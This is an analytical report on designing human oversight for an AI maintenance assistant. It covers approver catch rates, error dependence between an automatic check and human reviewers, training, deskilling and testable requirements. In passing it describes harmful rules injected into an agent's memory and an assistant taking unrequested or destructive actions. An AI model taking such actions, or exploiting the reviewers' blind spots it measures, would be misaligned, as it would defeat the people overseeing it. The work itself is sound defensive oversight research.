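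Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays. Those who saw an ordinary prompt blocked 45 per cent of the bad requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier events raised it to 68 per cent. The fourth display contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of the action, and its users blocked 76 per cent. The last improvement is uncertain, because with 20 people per display the data are also consistent with no difference.

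| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside the software industry | 20 volunteers per display |
| Bad actions among those reviewed | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| What made an action bad | It was clearly dangerous | The user had not asked for it | It broke the user's instructions |
| Share blocked | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45% to 76%, depending on the display |

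The gap is probably due in part to how often the reviewers saw a bad action. A reviewer will keep checking if every second request is wrong, but will learn that checking is a waste of time after approving 50 harmless commands. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and instructions, so comparing them cannot isolate this effect. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend studies that vary how often violations occur.

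The estimated failure rate also depends on which actions count as bad. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that action, participants blocked 68 per cent of the bad actions.

Only one in 1,000 of the desk's prompts is seriously harmful, so in this respect it is closer to Anthropic's experiment than to the other two. But its approvers have no coding to do, and the company can train them and give them a better display. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the display could help a great deal but would slow decisions down. The median decision took 33 seconds with the best display, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds a prompt, the desk would need eight approvers instead of five. The volunteers who used that display also rejected 14 per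 cent of the legitimate requests. At that rate, the desk would turn down about 680 sound actions a day.

### Why the control-room figures do not fit

Rearranging the second SPAR-H formula gives the adjustment needed to match the testers' miss rate of 86.4 per cent:

M = (0.864 ÷ 0.136) ÷ (0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 630

An analyst could get close to this by rating the time as barely adequate (10), the interface as poor (10) and the task as highly complex (5). These multiply to 500, which gives a miss rate of 83 per cent. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so few analysts would have called the task highly complex before seeing the results. The 83 per cent is also far above the range that Whaley and colleagues give as typical for errors made after something has gone wrong at a plant, which is 0.01 to 10 per cent. An analyst with enough freedom over the ratings can make SPAR-H reproduce almost any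 result afterwards, so a close match does not show that it is useful for forecasting.

The mismatch comes from the work the method was built for. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a related method assumes control-room crews who have trained together within set team structures and work processes, and it models their required responses to plant disturbances. Alarms and instruments usually alert these crews that something is wrong, and the crews then have to work out what it is and what to do. The desk's approver gets no alarm and has to suspect that a command is harmful before any diagnosis can begin.

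Another NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, treats detection as a separate function, alongside understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. That makes it a better framework for analysing the approver's errors, but it does not provide error rates for people supervising AI assistants.

The desk should therefore measure its own approvers' catch rate, for example by planting known errors among their prompts. It should measure the rate separately for each type of harmful action and for different points in the shift, because an average would hide a decline like the one the testers showed. It should also measure the share of sound actions the approvers reject. If the company uses an automatic check, the most useful figure is how many of the check's misses the approvers catch. The eight SPAR-H factors can still help the desk choose what to test. For example, if the analyst thinks the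 interface is the main problem, the company can test whether a different interface changes the catch rate.

### When the check and the approver miss the same things

We can multiply the miss rates of the check and the testers to get their combined miss rate only if a command that fools the check is no more likely than any other to fool a person. In that case, since the check misses 11 per cent and the testers miss 86.4 per cent, together they would miss 9.5 per cent.

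Engineers call a departure from this assumption "dependence." *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presents the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence. THERP uses *k*, the chance that a person fails at a task when nothing has gone wrong before, to calculate the chance that they fail after an earlier failure. The table applies THERP's equations to the testers' miss rate, treating the check's miss as the earlier failure.

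| Dependence | Equation | Chance that the person also misses | Chance that the person catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 87.1% | 12.9% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 93.2% | 6.8% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0% |

In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, or 5 per cent. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. Six is close to the number expected under high dependence.

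Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five equations are one equation with different weights. The weight, *a*, is 0 for no dependence, 50 per cent for high dependence and 100 per cent for complete dependence. They also show how to estimate it from counts. If the first safeguard fails *w* times and both fail *m* times:

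a = (m − wk) ÷ (w × (1 − k))

With *w* = 116, *m* = 110 and *k* = 0.864, the weight is about 62 per cent. This estimate is rough because it depends on only six catches. The true catch rate for such commands could plausibly be from 2 to 11 per cent, and at 11 per cent the dependence would be only slightly more than moderate. THERP's levels are also rough. According to Yang and Park, the original weights had no documented technical basis, and analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them.

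The testers and the check were never combined in layers, and neither knew what the other had decided, so the dependence between their errors must come from the commands, some of which were hard for both. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a command can be hard to judge when only earlier steps reveal the violation. Their software monitor missed 14 per cent of such violations, compared with 5 per cent of those visible in the request itself. People using their best display approved 28 per cent and 18 per cent respectively, although these groups were small.

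In practice, automation bias could increase the dependence, because an approver who knows that a check has already cleared a command has a reason to look less closely. Giving the approver different evidence from the check might reduce it. Yang and Park studied students operating a simulated nuclear plant, and their preliminary analysis found weaker dependence between two actions when the students performed them in different areas of the interface. Many of their estimates rest on only one or two cases in which both actions failed. Still, it makes sense to show the approver something the check does not use, such as which scheduled programs read a folder.

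People do sometimes catch what software misses. *VerificAgent* (2025) describes 60 attempts to slip harmful rules into an agent's long-term memory. Thirteen got past two automatic filters, and human reviewers removed all thirteen. One rule was never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. A reader can see that this is dangerous without knowing anything about the session, whereas the danger in "exports_old" depends on facts outside the prompt. Thirteen is also a small sample, so reviewers who catch only three in four harmful rules would occasionally catch all of them.

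### What the rates mean for the desk

If the rates from Anthropic's experiment applied to the desk's 4.8 seriously harmful actions a day, the results would be as follows.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that go ahead each day |
|---|---|
| Approver reviews everything | 4.1 |
| Check reviews everything and blocks what it flags | 0.53 |
| Both review everything, and either can block | 0.50 |
| Check escalates what it flags, and the approver decides | 2.5 to 4.2 |

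Adding five approvers to a check that already blocks harmful actions would prevent about one more harmful action every 37 working days, or seven a year. Five approvers are an expensive way to prevent so few. The company would probably gain more by narrowing the assistant's permissions or having the same people audit finished sessions.

In the last arrangement, which the staffing calculation used, the check sends 12 doubtful actions an hour to a person. It does much worse because the approver can allow harmful actions that the check flagged. The check would flag about 4.3 of the 4.8 harmful actions. In another part of Yan's study, a model escalated all seven unrequested actions to 44 participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. If the desk's approvers approved the same share, about 2.0 flagged actions would go ahead each day, in addition to the 0.53 that the check missed. The upper figure,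 4.2, assumes that the approvers do no better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked.

The approvers would probably do better than the testers because each escalation comes with a warning, they have three minutes to consider it, and about one in 22 escalations would be seriously harmful instead of one in 1,000. But the company should measure this before relying on it. For the worst actions, it can let the check's block stand unless the system owner lifts it, so that approvers have no choice to make.

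Feeling in control does not show that an arrangement works. Yan also tested a design in which 35 participants set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They blocked less than participants who reviewed every action individually, yet all three groups reported a high level of control.

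### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software that could move part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of this software activating when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it immediately with the controls and follow a memorised procedure. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how much protection the design needed.

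These assumptions were consistent with the aviation regulator's guidance, and Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator. But Boeing simulated only the movement of the tail, not the faulty sensor that could cause it. A faulty sensor would also shake the pilot's control column and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator therefore did not have to find the problem among several alarms.

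On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered the software, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading triggered the software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That crew apparently used the switches that disconnect the automatic movement, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and the data suggest that the switches were on again later. All 157 people on board died.

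Another crew had faced the fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the repeated movements, used the switches and landed safely, so it was possible to recover from the fault. According to the NTSB, the three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB cautioned that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which was the job of the accident investigations. It recommended that manufacturers consider how all the alerts from a failure would affect pilots, and that the regulator develop proven methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses.

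The maintenance desk could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose the company classifies the deletion of payroll records as a moderate risk because an approver would stop it, and gives the assistant permission on that basis. The classification then depends on a catch rate that nobody has measured. It would be safer to classify the action by its worst plausible consequence, and to lower the rating only after a test shows how often approvers catch bad deletions. The test should include the other demands that a system failure places on approvers. If a storage server breaks down, many of the 20 sessions may send unfamiliar prompts at once while employees call to ask what is wrong, and an approver who can spot a bad deletion on a quiet morning may miss it.

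## Choosing and training the overseers

Most of the catch rates measured so far came from volunteers and paid testers with no training in overseeing an assistant. A company can select and train its approvers, which HSI covers in its personnel and training domains. The U.S. Air Force's *HSI Domains* describes personnel as the "faces" that fill the authorised "spaces", or positions. The staffing calculation for the maintenance desk set the number of positions.

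### What the job requires

Personnel analysts use the task analysis to identify the knowledge, skills and abilities a person needs for each step. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) describe knowledge as "knowing about" something and skill as "knowing how to do" it. An ability is a more basic capacity, such as attention or memory, which training changes less.

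The analysts then compare this list with the people available. Schwartz and colleagues include the available workforce in their definition of the domain, so describing the ideal recruit is not enough. The comparison for the desk's approver might start like this.

| What the approver needs | Type | How to test a candidate | What to do if candidates lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What common commands do to files and data | Knowledge | Ask them to explain ten real commands | Teach it |
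| Which company systems depend on one another | Knowledge | Ask what would fail if a given server stopped | Teach it, and show the links on screen |
| Working out what a script will change | Skill | Give them a short script to read | Send scripts to a specialist |
| Noticing that a command goes beyond the request | Skill | Show them recorded prompts | Practise with feedback |
| Keeping track of several unfinished judgements | Ability | Interrupt them during the test | Give each approver fewer sessions |

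The last column matters because selection and training are only two of the remedies. A better display reduces what an approver has to know, and giving the assistant fewer permissions leaves the approver less to judge.

### When too few people qualify

If 5 per cent of prompts start scripts that take three minutes to read, the desk needs seven approvers at their screens, so the company must employ ten. All ten must be able to follow a script, because any prompt can go to any approver. Suppose 12 of the company's technicians want the work and can judge ordinary commands, but only four of them can follow a script.

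Teaching six more people to read scripts could take months. The company could instead have the software send scripts to a separate queue. The 30 scripts an hour create 1.5 person-hours of work, which requires three people at the 70 per cent ceiling. The other 570 prompts create 3.2 person-hours of work, which requires five.

| Arrangement | People at screens | Employees | Employees who must be able to read scripts |
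|---|---|---|---|
| One queue | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Separate queue for scripts | 8 | 11 | 4 |

The second arrangement costs one more salary, but the company can staff it with its current technicians. However, the script queue fails as soon as one of the four leaves. If the company cannot accept that risk, it can stop the assistant from running scripts on shared systems until more people qualify.

### Authority, rewards and interest

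A skilled approver can still be ineffective in a badly designed role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a philosophical account in which an effective overseer needs power, knowledge, control over their own attention, and the intention to do the job well.

For an approver at the desk, the power to intervene means being able to stop any session immediately, without asking the requester or a manager. The company also has to accept that some stops will be unnecessary, because an approver who has to justify every false alarm to an annoyed colleague will soon stop fewer sessions.

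An approver's intentions depend partly on what the company rewards. Allowing an action takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written reason, so any target for prompts answered per hour rewards approving. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when the work goes through. An approver should not, for example, report to the manager whose team is waiting for the repair. Paying approvers for rejections would be no better, because they could earn more by blocking sound work. The company can instead judge them on cases where it knows the right answer, counting both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

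It is harder to ensure that overseers find the work interesting. Faas and colleagues held four workshops, each with three people who had experience of marking student tests in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. They later judged this approach inefficient, and some described feeling useless, bored or tired.

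One participant enjoyed the work more than the others in the group after deciding to look for students whom the system had wrongly failed. This gave the work a purpose, but the participant had little reason to look for marks that were too high, because they thought extra points did students no harm. Similarly, an approver who likes helping colleagues may watch more closely for blocked repairs than for deletions that go too far. The company therefore has to tell people which errors matter and give them a reason to care.

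Faas and colleagues combined these findings with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, can be mastered, allows autonomy, involves other people and makes tolerable demands. They derived twelve considerations for designers, such as giving overseers varied cases and showing them what their interventions achieved. Some of the participants' own designs had no "accept" button for individual tests, because they were tempted to go back to marking when they had one. The desk cannot remove the button while every action needs approval, but it could do without one in audits of finished sessions. The workshops recorded what 12 people wanted and felt, but did not test whether more satisfying work leads overseers to catch more errors.

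### How military training is designed

Hawley and colleagues wrote their guide for crews who supervise automated air defences. Designers begin with a task analysis, breaking the job down until they reach skills trainees already have. They turn the remaining skills into learning objectives, then write scenarios containing events that call for each skill. They decide in advance how an observer will tell whether the trainee did the right thing, and how well the trainee must do it. After each exercise, an instructor works out why any mistakes occurred, explains the causes, and has the trainee practise the weak part again.

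Hawley and colleagues write that in this kind of job "the scenario is the curriculum". Trainees learn only what the scenarios make them do. Each scenario stops being useful after about three uses with the same group, because people recognise it and start playing to win.

Standards have to cover the whole job as well as its parts. A trainee could pass every separate task and still not understand the air battle. Similarly, an approver could explain each command correctly and still allow a leak that builds up over several prompts, each acceptable on its own.

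Training should end when the trainee reaches the standard, however long that takes. Hawley and colleagues compared the time it took to qualify for several similar jobs in the mid-2000s.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Army Patriot missile control officer | About 8 months |
| US Army Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
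| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

They also cite an estimate that becoming even an entry-level expert in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. They do not claim that the Israeli or air traffic figure is right, and longer courses alone do not prove that graduates perform better. For the desk, the assistant would go through several versions during two years of training. Most of the training should therefore cover the company's own systems, which change more slowly, with shorter retraining when the model changes.

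Israeli crews also take periodic practical examinations after they qualify, and anyone who fails is automatically taken off alert duty. The desk has no established interval to copy, so it could test approvers one, three and six months after training to find when their scores fall below the standard, and schedule refreshers before then.

### A training objective for the desk

A useful objective states the conditions, the action and the standard. One for the approver could be:

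- Condition: on the desk's normal display, at 120 prompts an hour for two hours, with 12 harmful actions among the 240 and no scenario the approver has seen before;
- Action: allow, reject or refer each action, and explain what any rejected or referred action would have changed;
- Standard: stop at least 11 of the 12 harmful actions, while rejecting or referring no more than 5 of the 228 sound ones.

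The limit on sound actions prevents an approver from passing by referring every action. All these numbers are assumptions, which the company would adjust to the harm it can tolerate.

Passing the test once is weak evidence of an approver's skill, because someone who stops 80 per cent of harmful actions in the long run would still have about a 27 per cent chance of stopping at least 11 out of 12. The company should therefore require several passes on different material. The test also contains far more harmful actions than a normal day. At the desk's real rate of one in 1,000, an approver would have to answer 12,000 prompts on average, or 100 hours' worth, to meet 12 of them. Passing shows that an approver can recognise harm when looking for it, but they may not be looking for it on a quiet afternoon.

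### Practising on recorded sessions

Trainees can replay prompts recorded at the desk to practise identifying the task, working out what a command does, comparing it with the request and making a decision. An instructor who knows how each session ended can tell them straight away whether they were right. In real work, they may not find out for weeks. The software can also replay 20 sessions at once so that trainees can practise switching between them.

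If a trainee rejects a command that the original approver allowed, a recording cannot show what the assistant would have tried instead. To practise handling what follows a rejection, trainees need a live assistant working on a copy of the company's systems. They also need a colleague to play the system owner, who may be busy, unhelpful or wrong.

Harmful cases for training are scarce. The desk receives about 96 seriously harmful actions in 20 working days, but it can train people only on the ones somebody has noticed. Trainers who rely on these will teach approvers to recognise errors the desk already catches. Trainers can add other cases by altering harmless recordings, such as by changing the target of a command, and by asking system owners which mistakes would hurt them most.

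### The Patriot missile system in 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot worked in lower and more crowded airspace, where the computer was more likely to mistake one object for another. He recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. After the system's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust it and reduced the crews' experience and training.

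During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units had 11 engagements. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three people. In the first friendly-fire incident, the computer classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing.

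That precaution failed when radar interference made a ballistic missile appear on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The units were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18. A "resume" button at the desk could lead to the same kind of mistake. After an incident, an approver might resume a paused session just to see what it does next, and release a queue of commands that the automatic check has already cleared.

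*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. They practised set drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. So the crews largely did what the Army had taught them, and they had no basis for judging when the computer was wrong.

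MANPRINT, the Army's HSI programme, had been running since the mid-1980s and did not prevent this. Its analysts kept assessing displays and collecting users' opinions while the operator's job changed from controlling the system to supervising it. When tests revealed human problems, developers often classified them as training issues to fix later, then mostly never fixed them. The maintenance desk would repeat this mistake if it introduced an automatic check and kept the old training. Its approvers would have learned to answer a stream of routine prompts, but their new job would be to investigate a few difficult ones.

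After 2003, the Army added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and similar errors were still frequent in a later test of improved software. Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, so he is not neutral, and his account gives no way to separate the effects of poor training from those of a design that gave crews ten seconds to decide. He came to doubt that training is enough, and thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

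Hawley and colleagues recommended teaching operators how reliable the automation is, why it fails and in which situations. The Patriot's developers could have taught some of this from their test results. The desk can teach its approvers little beyond the assistant's failure rates, so they need practice with surprises. Hawley and colleagues warn against simply adding the last accident to the course, because trainees come to treat it as one more routine. After the "exports_old" incident, a trainer could vary the fault by having the assistant empty a table, rename a file or move a scheduled job, so that trainees learn to look for hidden dependencies in general.

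### The irony of automation

Designers automate a job because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, but they keep a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge's irony of automation is that the person is out of practice by the time they have to take over. Hawley and colleagues also cite Bainbridge's point that an automated workplace is often a poor place to learn. Beginners on manual equipment move gradually from easy tasks to hard ones, but when a machine does the easy tasks, beginners have to start with the hard ones.

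The desk's first approvers would have spent years clearing servers and repairing reports by hand. They would recognise a strange command because they had typed many normal ones. Three years later, they might not have typed a command since becoming approvers, and new approvers might never have typed one.

### Evidence from endoscopy

Some of the best measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen as a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of examinations done without the software, before and after it came into routine use. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these unassisted examinations before and 22.4 per cent after. Other changes between the two periods, such as in the mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. Sánchez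 treats the result as a hypothesis to test.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

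| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was gone. For all 13 doctors together, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from about 30 per cent to 26, but hardly with one as large as in Poland. However, the two studies counted different kinds of growths, and the Norwegian doctors had used the software for only about 70 to 310 examinations each. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

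In a study by Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors found more growths while the software was running. The researchers expected them to keep that improvement without it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant gain in the doctors' own skill. New approvers who train with the automatic check's result on screen could also fail to improve their own judgment, so trainees should commit to a decision before they see it.

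The evidence on programmers is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who learn a task with an AI agent may never acquire the skills they need to oversee it, and that experts rely too much on agents for work just outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer uses one to write code in an unfamiliar language. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and developers' own reports, which can identify the problem but cannot measure how much skill anyone has lost.

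The colonoscopy results also don't transfer directly to an approver at a desk, because the doctors still handled the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, while an approver stops doing maintenance altogether. The approver's skills may therefore fade faster than the doctors' did, though no study here has measured that.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that an overseer needs attention, critical judgement, knowledge of the work and awareness of what the agent is doing, and that supervising an agent wears down all four because it involves long periods of passive approval. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, tired users who accept anything fluent may also teach it to produce plans that are easy to accept.

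The argument combines fatigue and loss of skill, which need different remedies. Fatigue develops within a session and eases with rest. The fall in the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, from 17 to 5 per cent, is consistent with fatigue. Loss of skill develops over months, and short breaks do not reverse it. The evidence for it is mixed and comes mostly from people who used AI for their own work. The desk has good reason to rotate its approvers during the day, and a weaker but still sensible reason to protect their long-term skills.

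Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that the effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also point to users' reports of declining attention, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and the speed at which agents change. The contrast with search engines is sound, but it shows that overseeing agents is harder, not that it erodes skill. Writing essays also differs greatly from reviewing commands, and the Norwegian trial supports the view that the loss of skill can be small when people keep doing the work. The point about speed is stronger, since a habit that suits one version of an agent may not suit the next.

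Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that using explanations takes the same judgement that is fading, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift or a mismatch between the person and the job. Their reply holds for fatigue, authority and incentives, but is less convincing for knowledge, because some tools reduce what a person has to know. For example, an approver needs little expertise to act on a line stating that payroll reads a folder every Friday, but much more if that line is missing.

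Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has demonstrated that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, as some people expect, and that current rules still require it. Until models reach that point, improving them makes the approver's job harder. If the desk's assistant became ten times safer, an approver would wait ten times as long between harmful actions and get less practice at recognising them.

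### Keeping the skill

Mitchell and colleagues' most direct remedy is for overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI. To keep approvers able to do the job they supervise, the desk could reserve some real maintenance requests for them to carry out by hand, one day a fortnight each. Its seven employees together have 42 hours a day for prompts, and staffing the five screens takes 40. Taking away a tenth of their time would leave 37.8 hours, so the company would have to employ an eighth person.

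The company can test whether time away from the desk is maintaining the approvers' skills. Each approver could complete a set of maintenance tasks without help before starting the job, and a similar set every six months afterward. A few technicians who stayed in their old jobs should take the same tests. If everyone's scores fall, the tests have probably become harder or the systems have changed. If only the approvers' scores fall, they need more time away from the desk.

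## Choosing a design and writing it as requirements

The company could keep its approvers in practice by having them do some maintenance by hand, but it would then need an eighth employee. A training specialist would probably recommend the manual work, while a manpower planner would probably object to the extra position. HSI adds a trade-off analysis, which neither domain has on its own. Analysts work out the benefits and drawbacks of each option in every domain before the organisation commits to one.

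In an example from the Department of Defense, a programme cuts the number of maintainers, so those who remain have to do more and may need more training. The department also warns that specialists in separate teams can change a design without realising how this affects the other domains. At the maintenance desk, the company could make up for having fewer approvers with more training, a better display or a less autonomous assistant, though the last would leave technicians with more maintenance to do themselves.

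### One pilot or two

*Human Factors Integration* (Booher, 1997) describes a trade-off analysis for the Comanche, a US Army reconnaissance and attack helicopter. The Army hoped that a single pilot could fly it. Analysts used a workload model to predict how many times the planned missions would overload the crew.

| Crew | Overloads without automation | Overloads with automation |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 263 | 10 |
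| Two people | 43 | 0 |

Automation helped more than a second crew member did, but only the two together eliminated the overloads. The second seat also had a drawback in another domain, because the extra cockpit equipment would need 12 per cent more maintenance support. The Army accepted this and chose two seats. These predictions came from a model and were only as good as its workload ratings, but they let the Army compare the options before building the helicopter.

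### Three designs for the desk

The desk's company can do the same with the figures it already has. In the first design, approvers review every prompt. In the second, an automatic check reviews every action and escalates the doubtful ones to approvers. The third also changes the company's systems so that half of the harmful action types become reversible. For example, deleted files could go to a holding area for 30 days, and databases could keep earlier versions of each table.

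| Design | Approvers at screens | Employees needed | Seriously harmful actions that go ahead each day | Where most of the burden falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approvers review every prompt | 5 | 7 | 4.1 | Manpower |
| 2. Check, with approvers on escalations | 2 | 3 | 0.53 | Training, because approvers see mainly difficult cases |
| 3. Check, approvers on escalations, and half the harmful types reversible | 2 | 3 | 0.53, of which 0.26 are irreversible | Training, and engineering work by system owners |

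None of these results comes from a working desk. They depend on the following inputs.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, and share seriously harmful | 600 an hour, 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| Time for a prompt and for an escalation | 20 seconds and 6 minutes | Assumed |
| Share of actions the check escalates | 2% | Assumed |
| Time each employee has for the screens | 6 hours a day | Assumed |
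| Most an approver should be busy | 70% of the time | Borrowed from research on supervising automated vehicles |
| Approvers' catch rate | 13.6% | Borrowed from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers |
| Check's catch rate | 89% | Borrowed from the same experiment |
| Flagged harmful actions that people release | None | Assumed, as the best case |
| Harmful actions the company can make reversible | Half, with the check missing both halves equally often | Assumed |

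If harmful actions were twice as common, the daily figures would all double and the designs would rank in the same order. The results depend much more on the assumption that people never release a harmful action the check has flagged. If approvers can release any action, and judge no better than people did in the experiments, the second design lets 2.5 to 4.2 harmful actions through per day, which at the upper end is no safer than the first design.

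The company therefore has to decide who can lift a block. In the third design, the software can send irreversible actions to the system owner and leave the reversible ones to approvers, so an approver's mistake causes repairable damage. System owners know their own systems, but no experiment has measured how often they would wrongly lift a block. If they did no better than the people in the experiments, 1.3 to 2.1 irreversible harmful actions would still go ahead each day.

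More training wouldn't fix the first design. Even if a course doubled the approvers' catch rate from 13.6 to 27.2 per cent, they would still let through about 3.5 harmful actions a day. The best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment might reduce that number to about 1.2, but the desk would then need eight approvers instead of five. Making half the harmful types reversible would leave 2.1 irreversible harmful actions a day in the first design. That is a bigger improvement than doubling the catch rate, and it wouldn't depend on anyone's attention late in a shift.

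The third design looks best on these figures, but it has drawbacks that the daily totals don't include. About one reversible harmful action would go ahead every four working days, and someone would have to notice it before the holding period ended. Some harm can't be made reversible. For example, restoring a backup doesn't help if the assistant has sent customer records to the wrong person.

The design also depends heavily on the check. The Department of Defense advises programmes to prepare alternatives when they rely on new technology to reduce staffing, in case the technology works less well than expected. If the check failed, all 600 prompts an hour would go to two approvers. At 20 seconds per prompt, and with the 70 per cent ceiling, they could cover only eight of the 20 sessions, so the desk would have to pause the other 12.

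### Writing a requirement that someone can test

Once the company has chosen a design, it has to write down what the design must achieve. "A human shall remain in the loop" is not enough. It doesn't specify which human, what they must do or how well they must do it, so an approver who allowed everything would satisfy it.

The US Air Force's *Human Systems Integration Requirements Pocket Guide* (Simpkiss, 2009) lists eight marks of a good requirement: measurable, attainable, necessary, correct, unambiguous, orderly (users have set its priority), organised (traceable to a need) and results-oriented. A results-oriented requirement should describe what the system has to achieve and leave the engineers to work out how. Keeping a human in the loop is one way to prevent harm, so requiring it prescribes part of the design without requiring any reduction in harm.

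In the guide's format, a requirement has a minimum, written with "shall", a target, written with "should", and a rationale for both numbers. One example is a display that soldiers wear on patrol. They must be able to read it by day and night with their heads up, and at night an enemy 10 to 50 metres away must not see its light. According to the rationale, the light matters little beyond 50 metres because the soldiers' night-vision goggles already give off light visible at up to that range, and soldiers stop using the display within 10 metres of the enemy. If the Army bought goggles that gave off less light, a reader would know to reconsider the 50-metre limit.

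Approved military documents do not always meet this standard. One of Simpkiss's sample requirements is that human engineering be "in compliance with current HF Engineering practices". Another is that crews work "without experiencing task saturation", but it includes no way to measure task saturation.

For the desk, a detection requirement could read: "On the normal display, with six escalations an hour and at any point in the shift, a trained approver shall reject at least 90 per cent of the seriously harmful reversible actions that the check escalates, and should reject 98 per cent." The table lists the parts of this requirement and adds three more.

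| Requirement | User and task | Conditions | Measure | Minimum | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A trained approver decides on escalated reversible actions | Normal display, six escalations an hour, any point in the shift | Share of seriously harmful actions rejected | 90% | 98% |
| Time to stop | An approver stops a session and any script it has started | All 20 sessions running, another escalation open | Time from the first warning on screen until the last command stops | 30 seconds in 95% of trials | 10 seconds in 95% of trials |
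| Workload | Each approver handles escalations | Every hour, including month-end payroll | Share of the hour spent on them, including time to regain context | No more than 70% | No more than 60% |
| Staffing | The desk manager keeps trained approvers at their screens | Whenever 20 sessions are running, including during leave and illness | Number of approvers present | 2 | 3 |

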